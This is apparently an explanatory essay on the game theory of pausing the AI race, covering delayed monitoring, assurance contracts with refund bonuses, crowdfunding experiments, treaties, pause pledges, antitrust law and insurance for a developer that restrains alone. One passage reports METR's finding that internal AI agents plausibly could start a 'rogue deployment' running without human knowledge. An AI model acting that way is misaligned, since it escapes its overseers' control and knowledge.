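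This result no longer holds when firms learn of a rival's stop after a delay. If the news travels slowly enough, both firms can race forever in equilibrium, and catastrophe is then certain. In one example, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. If the news travels fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first. The average time they lose waiting for each other is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

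A surprising result appears when each firm also fears that its rival is a type that never stops. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, since an ordinary rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, which can ruin a plan to stop together. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is an ordinary one. (So little trust can be enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever.)

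| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Just over 2.3 | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | Both always race forever |
| Below 0.56 | Stopping first is worthwhile, so ordinary firms can stop in sequence |

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, and a larger one would undo the harm. The risk seems greatest for commitments a developer can't take back. If a pause is easy to reverse, a developer has less reason to wait for proof that its rivals are pausing too, because it can resume work when it discovers that they aren't.

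### Assumptions about firms and safety

The model of pacing has two firms with the same profit function and the same top speed. A third firm would also have to detect a breakaway and respond to it, and a firm that never paced itself would keep pushing capability above the safety threshold. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms in a model where each divides its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI.

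Everyone in the pacing model also knows where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. Real developers disagree about both, so one could believe it was pacing while its rival saw it racing. If the response to a breakaway is to race forever, one such misreading would end the agreement. Because the rate g is fixed, firms in the model also can't speed up safety by moving staff to it during a slowdown, though the chance to do so is one of the main reasons people give for slowing down.

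The firms care only about profit, and a catastrophe costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. A desire for prestige or power would make it harder. The most profitable arrangement for the firms is also not always the safest. For some payoffs in the middle region, both firms can earn more by taking turns making risky advances than by pacing.

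The extension with a lag leaves out a danger that may already exist, because it assumes that an internal model creates no risk until its owner deploys it. METR concluded that AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. If undeployed models are dangerous, a rival's secret race puts the pacing firm at risk before the rival deploys anything the firm could see.

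## Assurance contracts: promises that bind only if enough others join

A developer that restrains itself first may end up doing so alone, and developers that only offer to go second may wait for each other forever. An assurance contract is meant to avoid both problems. Each party signs a promise of restraint that binds nobody until a set number of parties have signed. The signature that reaches that number binds all the signers at once, so nobody has to stop first. If too few sign, the signers remain free to race.

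### What signing does to the four payoffs

In the worked model at 15% danger with l = 10, R is 0, T is −5, P is −13.5 and S is −22. Suppose the contract needs both developers' signatures, and that a developer keeps to it once bound. If both sign, each gets R. If either refuses, the contract binds neither, both race and each gets P. A developer that signs therefore can't end up restraining itself alone (S), and one that refuses can't race while the other holds back (T). Signing yields 0 if the other developer signs and −13.5 if it doesn't, while refusing always yields −13.5, so signing is the better choice if there is any chance that the other will sign.

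"Nobody signs" is still an equilibrium. A developer that is certain its rival will refuse gets −13.5 whatever it does, so it has no reason to sign. Signing probably also lowers its payoff, for example by taking up lawyers' time and prompting awkward questions from investors. If signing lowers the payoff by 1, a tenth of the prize, a developer that is certain its rival will refuse does better by refusing too. A developer should sign if it thinks the chance that its rival will sign is at least 1/(R − P), which here is 7%.

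| Danger | Loss from losing (l) | Confidence needed to restrain without a contract | Confidence needed to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 63% | 7% |
| 15% | 90 | 89% | 2% |
| 20% | 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20% | 90 | 80% | 2% |

So the contract replaces one assurance game with another that requires much less trust. A greater fear of losing now makes agreement easier, because it lowers both P and S, but S no longer affects the decision.

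Requiring more signers raises the necessary confidence further. If five developers must all sign at 15% danger with l = 10, and they decide independently, each has to be 48% confident that each of the others will sign, still well below the 89% they would need without a contract.

A binding contract can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, since both developers still prefer mutual restraint to a race. But each would gain by breaking the contract while the other kept it, so somebody would have to enforce it.

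### Streetlights and dikes

Economists developed the idea to explain how people could pay for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) uses the example of a streetlight. Each neighbour offers any amount of money, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and returns the money if they don't. Such mechanisms are now called provision-point mechanisms.

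Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the outcomes of this game are exactly the "core", the outcomes that no group of neighbours could improve on by itself. The proof needs a stricter notion of equilibrium than usual, in which neighbours never use a strategy if another strategy always does at least as well and sometimes better, and they allow for a small chance that others will do something unintended. Since a failed offer costs nothing, that small chance rules out the outcome in which nobody offers anything. It would not be enough if making an offer had a cost, as in the table above. Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that all the neighbours know what the light is worth to one another, which they call a very strong assumption.

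Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If everyone helps, each person gets 900. Someone who helps alone loses 100, while someone who stays at home while the others build gets 950. People may therefore stay at home because they fear wasting their effort or because they want a free ride.

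The mayor can remove the first reason, the risk of losing 100, by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. Volunteers then get 0 if too few turn up, but someone who stays at home while others build the dike still gets 950. If work starts only when everyone in town takes part, nobody can free ride, because a single absence means no dike. Everyone helping is then an equilibrium, but so is nobody turning up, because anyone who expects the others to stay away has no reason to go to the town hall.

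### Paying signers if the contract fails

In Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, an organiser promises each signer a bonus if too few people sign. If enough sign, each pays an agreed price and the organiser provides the good. When everyone's signature is required and the price is slightly below what the good is worth to each person, signing is the better choice whatever the others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a person asked to pledge $80 for something worth $100 to him. If the others pledge, he gains $20 by joining them, and if they don't, he collects the bonus.

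Suppose an organiser offers the two developers a bonus of 2, and signing still costs 1.

| One developer's choice | Other signs | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign an ordinary assurance contract | −1 | −14.5 |
| Sign with a bonus of 2 | −1 | −12.5 |
| Refuse | −13.5 | −13.5 |

With the bonus, signing is better in both columns, so "nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium. Any bonus larger than the cost of signing would have the same effect. The bonus could still be a lot of money. If winning the race is worth $100 billion, a bonus of 2 is $20 billion.

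The organiser bears the cost of failure. If both developers prefer mutual restraint and reason correctly, both sign and the organiser pays nothing. If one refuses anyway, the organiser owes 2. With five developers who must all sign, it could owe four bonuses of 2, or 8. It could cover this risk by charging each developer a fee of 2 if the pause goes ahead. A developer would still much rather pay the fee than race, and the organiser would break even if the chance of a single refusal were about 56%.

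Refusals are likely if the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the good. Tabarrok considers a case where each person's valuation is private and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a known maximum, and the good costs nothing to produce. In a large group, the organiser then makes the most profit by requiring about half the group to sign, and the contract fails about half the time.

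The bonus also makes it harder for an organiser to tell from the signatures which companies are willing to pause. If four AI companies are sure that a fifth will refuse, each of the four can sign just to collect the money, even if it doesn't want to pause.

### What happened in the laboratory

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first laboratory test of the idea. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports a later experiment that was closer to real crowdfunding. Groups of ten Purdue University students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student knew only their own value for the project, which was between 20 and 100. Everyone could watch the pledges arrive, and nobody could withdraw one. If the group missed the target, the students got their pledges back,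 in some versions with a 20% bonus.

| Bonus if the target was missed | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Average bonus bill per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% (74 of 170) | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% (133 of 220) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% (154 of 230) | 50 | 13 |

Without a bonus, groups that started slowly tended to fail by a wide margin, as expected if "nobody contributes" is an equilibrium. The bonus on all pledges brought most groups close to the target, but many students waited until the last few seconds and then misjudged what the others would do. Restricting the bonus to the first minute led students to pledge earlier. The difference in success between the two kinds of bonus was not statistically significant, but the early bonus cost the organiser much less. If the organiser kept a margin of about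 10% on funded projects, the early bonus paid for itself.

AI companies would face a yes-or-no choice. *Breaking Ground* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2026) tested this kind of choice with owners deciding whether to sell their assets to a developer who needed several of them. An owner who held out could earn more if enough others sold. In the second half of the sessions, offering a bonus raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed to sell.

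These results support the theory that bonuses make failure less likely, but in the crowdfunding experiment a third of projects still failed under the best scheme. All of those projects were also worth more than they cost. An organiser of an AI pause could not assume the same of a pause, since some developers may prefer a race to a pause.

### How many signatures?

Many treaties are assurance contracts between states, because they take effect only after a stated number of ratifications. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. It took effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after it opened for signature. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries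 a reason to join.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has a much stricter condition, because 44 named states must all ratify it before it enters into force. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 were missing, including the United States, China and India, and the treaty was still not in force. Even if each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only 10%. Yet North Korea was the only country to carry out a nuclear test explosion from 1999 to 2023, so states can restrain themselves for years even if an assurance contract never takes effect.

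A high threshold gives every party a veto, but a low one can bind the signers while a dangerous rival races. Suppose six AI companies are racing at 15% danger with l = 10, and exactly five have signed. If the contract requires six signatures, all six companies keep racing and each expects a payoff of −19.2. If it requires only five, the signers pause and the sixth company races alone, with probability f of finishing a system before the pause ends. Each signer then expects −22f, which is better than −19.2 as long as f is below 87%. Requiring the sixth signature would therefore prevent a worthwhile pause unless the sixth company was very likely to finish a system in that time.

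The lower threshold has a drawback if any company would like to race alone. A company that puts the danger at 15% would rather join, because it expects 0 from joining and −5f from staying out. But if it puts the danger at 5%, it expects to gain 5f from staying out, so it hopes the other five will sign without it. If all six companies estimate the danger this low, each wants to be the one left out. In Tabarrok's model, too, when the threshold is below the full number, exactly as many people sign as the contract needs, and the rest free-ride. A lower threshold therefore suits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma.

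The threshold could be a share of the computing power used for AI instead of a number of companies. The Montreal Protocol similarly counted consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Small companies then couldn't block the contract by refusing to join, though one with unusually good algorithms could still be dangerous.

### Conditional pause pledges in AI

Activists have asked for something close to an assurance contract since 2025. That September, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in support of Guido Reichstadter, who was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* (2025), Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

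Hassabis came close to making such a promise at Davos in January 2026. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing, he answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In March, the protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked the head of every major lab to commit publicly to a conditional global pause. For a second march in July, Trazzi added China to the condition and pointed out that chief executives who say what they "expect" have not committed to anything.

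If every company made the promise Trazzi wanted, in the same words and with legal force, the result would be an assurance contract with a threshold of 100%. The wording would need work, because a promise to stop if the others "agree" to stop can take effect when the last company signs, but a promise to stop if the others "do the same" could leave each company waiting for the others to stop first. If the promise also depends on China, a chief executive who is sure that China will refuse gives up nothing by signing, so the signature is little evidence of what the company would do if China accepted.

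The parties would also have to agree on what they are promising. "Frontier development" could mean only large training runs, or it could also include research on algorithms, which is harder to verify. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers stop together when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. This gives them a definite trigger, but they have to agree on the tests. A contract also needs an end date or a rule for ending the pause, and the marchers' demand specifies neither.

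Somebody has to certify that enough parties have joined. For the test-ban treaty, the United Nations Secretary-General receives the ratifications, and counting them is easy. With AI companies, it would be harder to decide who must join, and whether a new or secret project means that the threshold has not been reached. *AI companies' commitments* recommends that a lab making a conditional promise also explain how the others could give it the assurance it needs. Otherwise, the lab could always say that it was not yet satisfied.

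Employees could sign instead of companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to walk away from work on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees sign at each frontier lab, and suggests seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would verify where signers work, publish only a running count for each unnamed lab, and reveal the signers' names if every lab reached N. This would protect signers while they wait, and researchers could see from the count how many colleagues are willing. In the crowdfunding experiment, however, a publicly visible slow start discouraged later pledges.

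According to the proposal, there may be no completely safe way to verify a work e-mail address. Once the names are public, signers could lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences. One reader objected that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff as well, because the less careful labs were only two to five months behind. Even if N employees left a large lab, it might not slow much, so the threshold could be reached without producing restraint.

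### What competition law allows

An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts treat price fixing and dividing up markets as illegal in themselves, but usually weigh the benefits of other agreements against the harm to competition. It calls a coordinated pause a hard case. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even the verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

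Legal uncertainty alone may stop a company from signing. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs, even about security. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

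If developers can be sued over public statements, they could also be sued over a signed contract, even one that never reached its threshold. That risk adds to the cost of signing. With a 15% danger and l = 10, raising this cost from 1 to 3 raises the confidence a developer needs from 7% to 22%.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion or the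 agencies need to give clearer guidance. Guidance covering a specific contract would make signing it easier, without excusing the companies from competition law in general. A treaty between states would avoid much of the problem, since governments could then require the slowdown by law.

### After the last signature

The contract protects a signer only until enough others have joined. After that, a company that keeps its promise while another secretly races gets S, as it would without a contract.

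At 15% danger with l = 10, a developer bound by the contract expects a payoff of −22c, where c is the chance it assigns to the other developer cheating. This is better than the −13.5 from an open race if c is below 61%, so a fairly suspicious developer might still sign. But if nobody enforces the contract, it has to decide again whether to keep it, and it will do so only if it is at least 63% confident that the other developer will too. If both developers put c at 50%, they would sign and then cheat. Signing alone may not give them the confidence they lack, for the reason Aumann gave about promises.

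Inspection can help by revealing a cheat sooner, and a payment to a party left restraining alone would raise S. The contract could also require each signer to post a deposit that it loses if it races. With a deposit of 2 and certain detection, the confidence a signer needs to keep its promise falls from 63% to 48%. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, it falls only to 56%.

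## Insuring the developer who restrains alone

A developer that restrains while its rival races gets S, whether it went first, trusted a promise or kept to a contract that the rival broke. An outsider could promise to compensate any developer in that position. Governments make a similar promise to bank depositors, and economists have studied how it changes what depositors do.

### How deposit insurance stops a bank run

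*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains how a healthy bank can collapse just because its depositors expect it to. A bank invests for the long term but lets depositors withdraw their money at any time. If too many withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its investments early and loses most of the return.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1, and the bank's investments are worth $100 after one year or $150 after two. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws after a year, and those who wait share whatever is left. If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays out $22, the other $78 grows to $117, and each person who waited gets about $1.46. If all 100 try to withdraw, the money runs out after about 90 of them, and anyone who waited would get nothing.

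A depositor does better by waiting if they expect no more than about 72 withdrawals, and by withdrawing if they expect more, so both a run and no run are equilibria. Waiting is like restraint and withdrawing is like racing, so a depositor who waits during a run is like a developer who restrains alone.

Diamond and Dybvig's remedy is a government guarantee that all depositors will get what the bank promised them. Someone who doesn't need cash then has no reason to join a run, whatever the others do. If the bank knows how many people will need cash early and depositors trust the guarantee, the government never has to pay.

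A private insurer can't promise more than its reserves allow, but a government can raise taxes, even from people who have already withdrawn their deposits. Diamond and Dybvig also prefer a binding guarantee to a central bank that can choose whether to lend to troubled banks, because depositors may run if they doubt it will lend. Diamond and Dybvig blame the Federal Reserve for lending too little in the 1930s.

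### Partial guarantees

Diamond and Dybvig's model can't predict how likely a run is. In *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner gave each depositor slightly inaccurate private information about the bank's long-term prospects. As in other global games, only one equilibrium remains, and a run happens when those prospects fall below a critical level. Many of these runs are still panics, in which depositors would have stayed if they had expected others to. The more a bank promises to people who withdraw early, the more likely a run becomes.

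This result needs a top dominance region. Goldstein and Pauzner suggest that a large outside investor could supply one by standing ready to buy a bank with excellent prospects and pay its debts. They find this plausible for a single bank, but less plausible if the bank represents the whole world economy, because there would be no outside money to draw on.

Guarantees can also change how banks behave. Allen, Carletti and colleagues (2013), in *Government Guarantees and Financial Stability*, found that banks take too much risk when the government protects their depositors, so a moderate guarantee is generally more efficient than a blanket one, even though it allows some panics. In a later version (2018), they concluded that guarantees make people better off overall but sometimes make runs more likely, because banks respond by offering better terms for early withdrawal.

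Bank runs are still common in laboratory experiments when deposit guarantees are weak. In *Experimental evidence on bank runs under partial deposit insurance*, Peia and Vranceanu used an insurance fund too small to repay everyone, so each depositor's cover depended on how many others ran. Runs were frequent, and more likely when depositors had only rough information about the fund's size. In *Experimental evidence on bank runs with uncertain deposit coverage*, Vranceanu and Peia (2019) found that uncertainty about the fund's size had almost no effect by itself, but a significant one when depositors were also unsure about each other.

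In another experiment, reported in *Preventing (panic) bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia let depositors move their money to a priority account within the same bank. The account earned less but paid out even in a run, and runs became less common. These results suggest that a fund for AI developers should be able to pay every claim that could arise at once, and that the developers should know it can.

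### How large the payment has to be

Suppose an insurer promises to pay t to a developer that restrains while its rival races. This raises the developer's payoff from S to S + t and leaves R, T and P unchanged. Restraint then becomes risk dominant when

**t > (P − S) − (R − T)**

and it becomes the best choice whatever the rival does when

**t > P − S**

At 15% danger with l = 10, P − S is 8.5 and R − T is 5. A payment above 3.5, or 35% of the value of winning, makes restraint risk dominant, and one above 8.5 makes it the best choice whatever others do. If the developer fears losing as much as a catastrophe (l = 90), these thresholds rise to 37.5 and 42.5. Payments between the two thresholds also lower the critical belief. With l = 10, a payment of 6 lowers it from 63% to 33%.

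These figures are averages over all outcomes when the rival races. In 15% of cases the race ends in catastrophe and money is useless, so the payment has to be larger in the other 85%. The amount due if the world survives is t/(1 − d).

| Danger | Loss from losing (l) | Payment due if the world survives: restraint risk dominant | Payment due if the world survives: restraint always best |
|---|---|---|---|
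| 15% | 10 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 15% | 90 | 44.1 | 50 |
| 20% | 10 | None needed | 10 |
| 20% | 90 | 37.5 | 50 |

The amounts in the last column equal (W + l)/2, so they don't depend on the danger. This is the value of the even chance of winning that a developer gives up when it stops while its rival races. Full cover compensates exactly for this loss, so the developer expects the same from restraining as from racing, and anything more makes restraint the better choice.

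Partial insurance can't make restraint the best reply to a racing rival at any level of danger. With l = 10, a payment of 5 lowers the danger at which restraint becomes risk dominant from 18.2% to 14.3%, but universal racing remains an equilibrium. At any danger above the 10% crossover, a payment slightly above 10 makes restraint risk dominant and stops universal racing from being an equilibrium.

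This insurance pays a developer only if it held back, whereas a refund bonus pays any developer that signed a contract too few others joined, even if it then races.

If both developers restrain, the insurer pays nothing. If there is a 20% chance that the rival is the kind that always races, full cover at 15% danger with l = 10 costs the insurer 1.7 on average. The developer could pay this as a premium and still expect −4.4 from restraining, compared with −13.5 from a race, provided that any other kind of rival restrains.

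### Covering one developer or both

If two developers both prefer mutual restraint, fully insuring one of them is enough to get both to restrain. Lab A, which has the cover, exercises restraint no matter what Lab B does. Lab B can work this out and, since R is greater than T, it restrains too. Economists call this approach "divide and conquer".

B has to know about A's insurance. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and anyone who gets an unexpected one assumes the others' offers haven't changed.

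*Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) bears on which developer the insurer should cover. It studies an organiser who pays people to join a project that is worth more to them if others join. Suppose Ann and Bob would each give up 10 by joining. Ann gains 6 if Bob joins too, while Bob gains only 2 if Ann does. If the organiser pays Ann 4 and Bob 8, both may join, but it is also possible that neither will. To rule that out, the organiser has to pay one of them the full 10. Paying Bob 10 and Ann 4 costs 14, while paying Ann 10 and Bob 8 costs 18, so it is cheaper to pay the full amount to Bob, who gains less from the other joining.

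Rent discounts in shopping malls fit this pattern. In American data that Bernstein and Winter cite, large "anchor" stores occupy more than 58% of the space but pay only 10% of the rent.

*Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2019) reached a similar result for a firm that wants 10 units of capital from one investor and 20 from another to fund a project. Each investor could earn a safe 10% elsewhere. The project needs an unknown amount of capital, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, and the firm pays a return only if the project succeeds.

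- If the small investor joins alone, the project succeeds a third of the time, so he needs a promised return of 30%. The large investor then joins for 10%, and the total cost is 5.
- If the large investor joins alone, it succeeds two thirds of the time, so she needs only 15%. The small investor then joins for 10%, and the total cost is 4.

In both examples, the person who loses least if the others stay out is the cheapest to win over first. In the worked model at 15% danger, full cover has to be worth 8.5 on average for a developer with l = 10 and 42.5 for one with l = 90, so the insurer should cover the less fearful one. If the developers differ in their chances of winning, the insurer should cover the one that is behind, because with l = 10, a developer with a 5% chance of winning a contested race needs cover worth 0.85 on average, while its rival needs 16.15.

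The large investor comes first in Halac and colleagues' example because her money helps the project even if nobody else joins. In the worked model, restraint by the leader alone prevents nothing, so being large only gives it more to lose. Insuring the laggard depends on the leader wanting to match the laggard's restraint, because the insurer would have to pay if the leader kept racing.

Offering developers different terms may be unpopular. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that the best scheme may have to reward identical people differently for doing the same thing. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, found that banning such differences reduces participation when people are more willing to join if others do. If a government had to offer every AI company the same terms, it might therefore get less restraint for the same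 money.

Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, argues for paying everyone a little instead. In an example, two people can each join a project at a cost of c, and each gets b if both join. Guaranteeing that one of them joins requires a subsidy of c. In the global game, each needs only c − b/2, because each subsidy also makes the other person more willing to join. If c is 6 and b is 10, this means paying 1 to each person rather than 6 to one.

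Chan (2025) gives some support to the unequal approach in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finding that in a large class of games a suitable divide-and-conquer scheme is best under many assumptions about which equilibrium people reach, from the worst possible one to the one that risk dominance would select between two people. The two approaches can also cost the same. In the example from Heijmans, an organiser who pays one person 6 could charge the other 4 for joining, for the same net cost of 2.

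Insurance changes the comparison because it pays only a developer who restrains alone, so at most one of the two can collect. At 15% danger with l = 10, an insurer that partially covers both developers stands to pay slightly more than 3.5 on average if one of them races, while an insurer that fully covers a single developer stands to pay slightly more than 8.5. Partial cover is cheaper, but both developers may still race if each expects the other to. It seems better suited to developers who already trust each other somewhat.

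Larger groups of developers require more insurance. If all five developers in a group have to restrain, covering one secures only that one's restraint, because the others still have to worry about each other. The insurer has to cover four of them fully before the fifth will follow. If the fifth races anyway, all four can claim, and the insurer owes 40 if the world survives, which is four times the value of winning.

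### What could serve as cover

There doesn't seem to be any cover designed for an AI developer that restrains alone, but several existing arrangements could be adapted.

| Form of cover | What a lone restrainer would get | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue guarantee | Promised sales of its existing products | Governments have made purchase commitments for vaccines, but not for AI restraint |
| Computing power | Chips or data centre time to help it catch up | Companies rent out computing power, but not as compensation for a pause |
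| Share in the winner's gains | Part of the rival's profits | Some AI companies own shares in others; broader profit-sharing is only proposed |
| Access to a rival's model | Use of the winner's best system | Companies sell access to public models; a right to use secret ones is only an idea |
| A rival's help | The rival stops competing and assists | OpenAI promised this in 2018, with conditions |

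A revenue guarantee most closely resembles deposit insurance, and a government could offer one to a developer without its rivals' cooperation. The guarantee can replace lost sales, but not lost influence over how the winner of the race uses its system. Providing computing power could do more to restore the developer's position, but would also enable it to start racing again.

Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, so it would have gained something if Anthropic had won. Such shares are weak insurance for restraint because the owner benefits from a rival's victory whether or not the owner restrained. In the worked model at 15% danger with l = 10, giving a developer 14% of the rival's winnings lowers its critical belief only from 63% to 61%.

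A payment that the winner owes only to a developer that held back would work much better, because it lowers T as well as raising S. At 15% danger, restraint becomes risk dominant when this payment is worth more than 1.75 on average, half of what an outside insurer would need to promise. The winner would then owe about a fifth of its winnings if the world survives. The nearest proposal is the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in 2020, in which AI companies would promise in advance to share extremely large profits. It was meant to benefit humanity in general rather than rivals that had paused.

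In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to separate agreements. A careful leader could slow down more safely if its rivals had all made this promise. But a developer that stopped altogether might no longer be close to building AGI, so it could lose this protection by restraining itself. OpenAI would also have decided whether the other project qualified.

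### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank's depositors can lose only their deposits, and the government that insures them is much larger than the bank. If winning an AI race is worth $100 billion, full cover costs $100 billion for a developer with l = 10 and $500 billion for one with l = 90. A rich government might be able to promise a company that much. A state that fears a decisive loss of power may have no suitable insurer, because the winner could become strong enough to ignore any claim. This is a harder version of the problem Goldstein and Pauzner noted with rescuing a whole world economy.

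A government could insure its own companies against a foreign rival it doesn't control. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) studies this kind of problem, in which an organiser wants to guarantee one outcome but can't tie its payments to what an outsider does. An American guarantee might lead a Chinese developer to restrain if that developer preferred mutual restraint. If the developer preferred to race, the American government would have to pay just after its own side had lost.

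Proof is also harder to get. A bank can check how much a depositor left in an account, but an AI insurer has to establish that one developer stopped and another didn't. Halac and colleagues point out that payments tied to other people's choices could rule out the bad outcome at no extra cost, but that firms often can't use them. Bernstein and Winter report no sign of such terms in data on more than 2,500 store contracts. An AI insurer could avoid part of the problem by paying only if a rival built superintelligence, which would be hard to hide for long. It would still need inspectors to check that the claimant had held back.

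An insured developer might race in secret and falsely claim the payment if it lost. Suppose half of these false claims succeed. At 15% danger with l = 10, the payment due if the world survives would have to rise from 10 to about 13.3 for honest restraint to be as good as secret racing.

Two developers could also agree that one will race while the other claims the insurance, and split the payout. At 15% danger with l = 10, a real race by one of them lowers their combined payoff by an average of 27 relative to restraint by both, while full cover brings in only 8.5. They would do better to fake a race, for example by announcing a large training run that never takes place. Paying out only if a superintelligence is actually built would prevent this too.

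Insurance fails in a different way if racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. At 5% danger with l = 10, full cover is worth 9.5 on average. A covered Lab A prefers to stop and claim when Lab B races. But B gets 5 by racing alone and 0 by restraining, so B races and the insurer pays every time. Covering both labs wouldn't help, because each would still race if it expected the other to stop. The two could now profit slightly even by arranging a real race, since they would lose 9 together and collect 9.5.

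Only a payment from the racer can change this, because an outside insurer's money does not change T. At 5% danger, a developer would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone only if racing alone meant owing its rival more than 5 on average, or slightly over half of its winnings. Someone would also have to be able to collect the money from a company that controlled a superintelligence.
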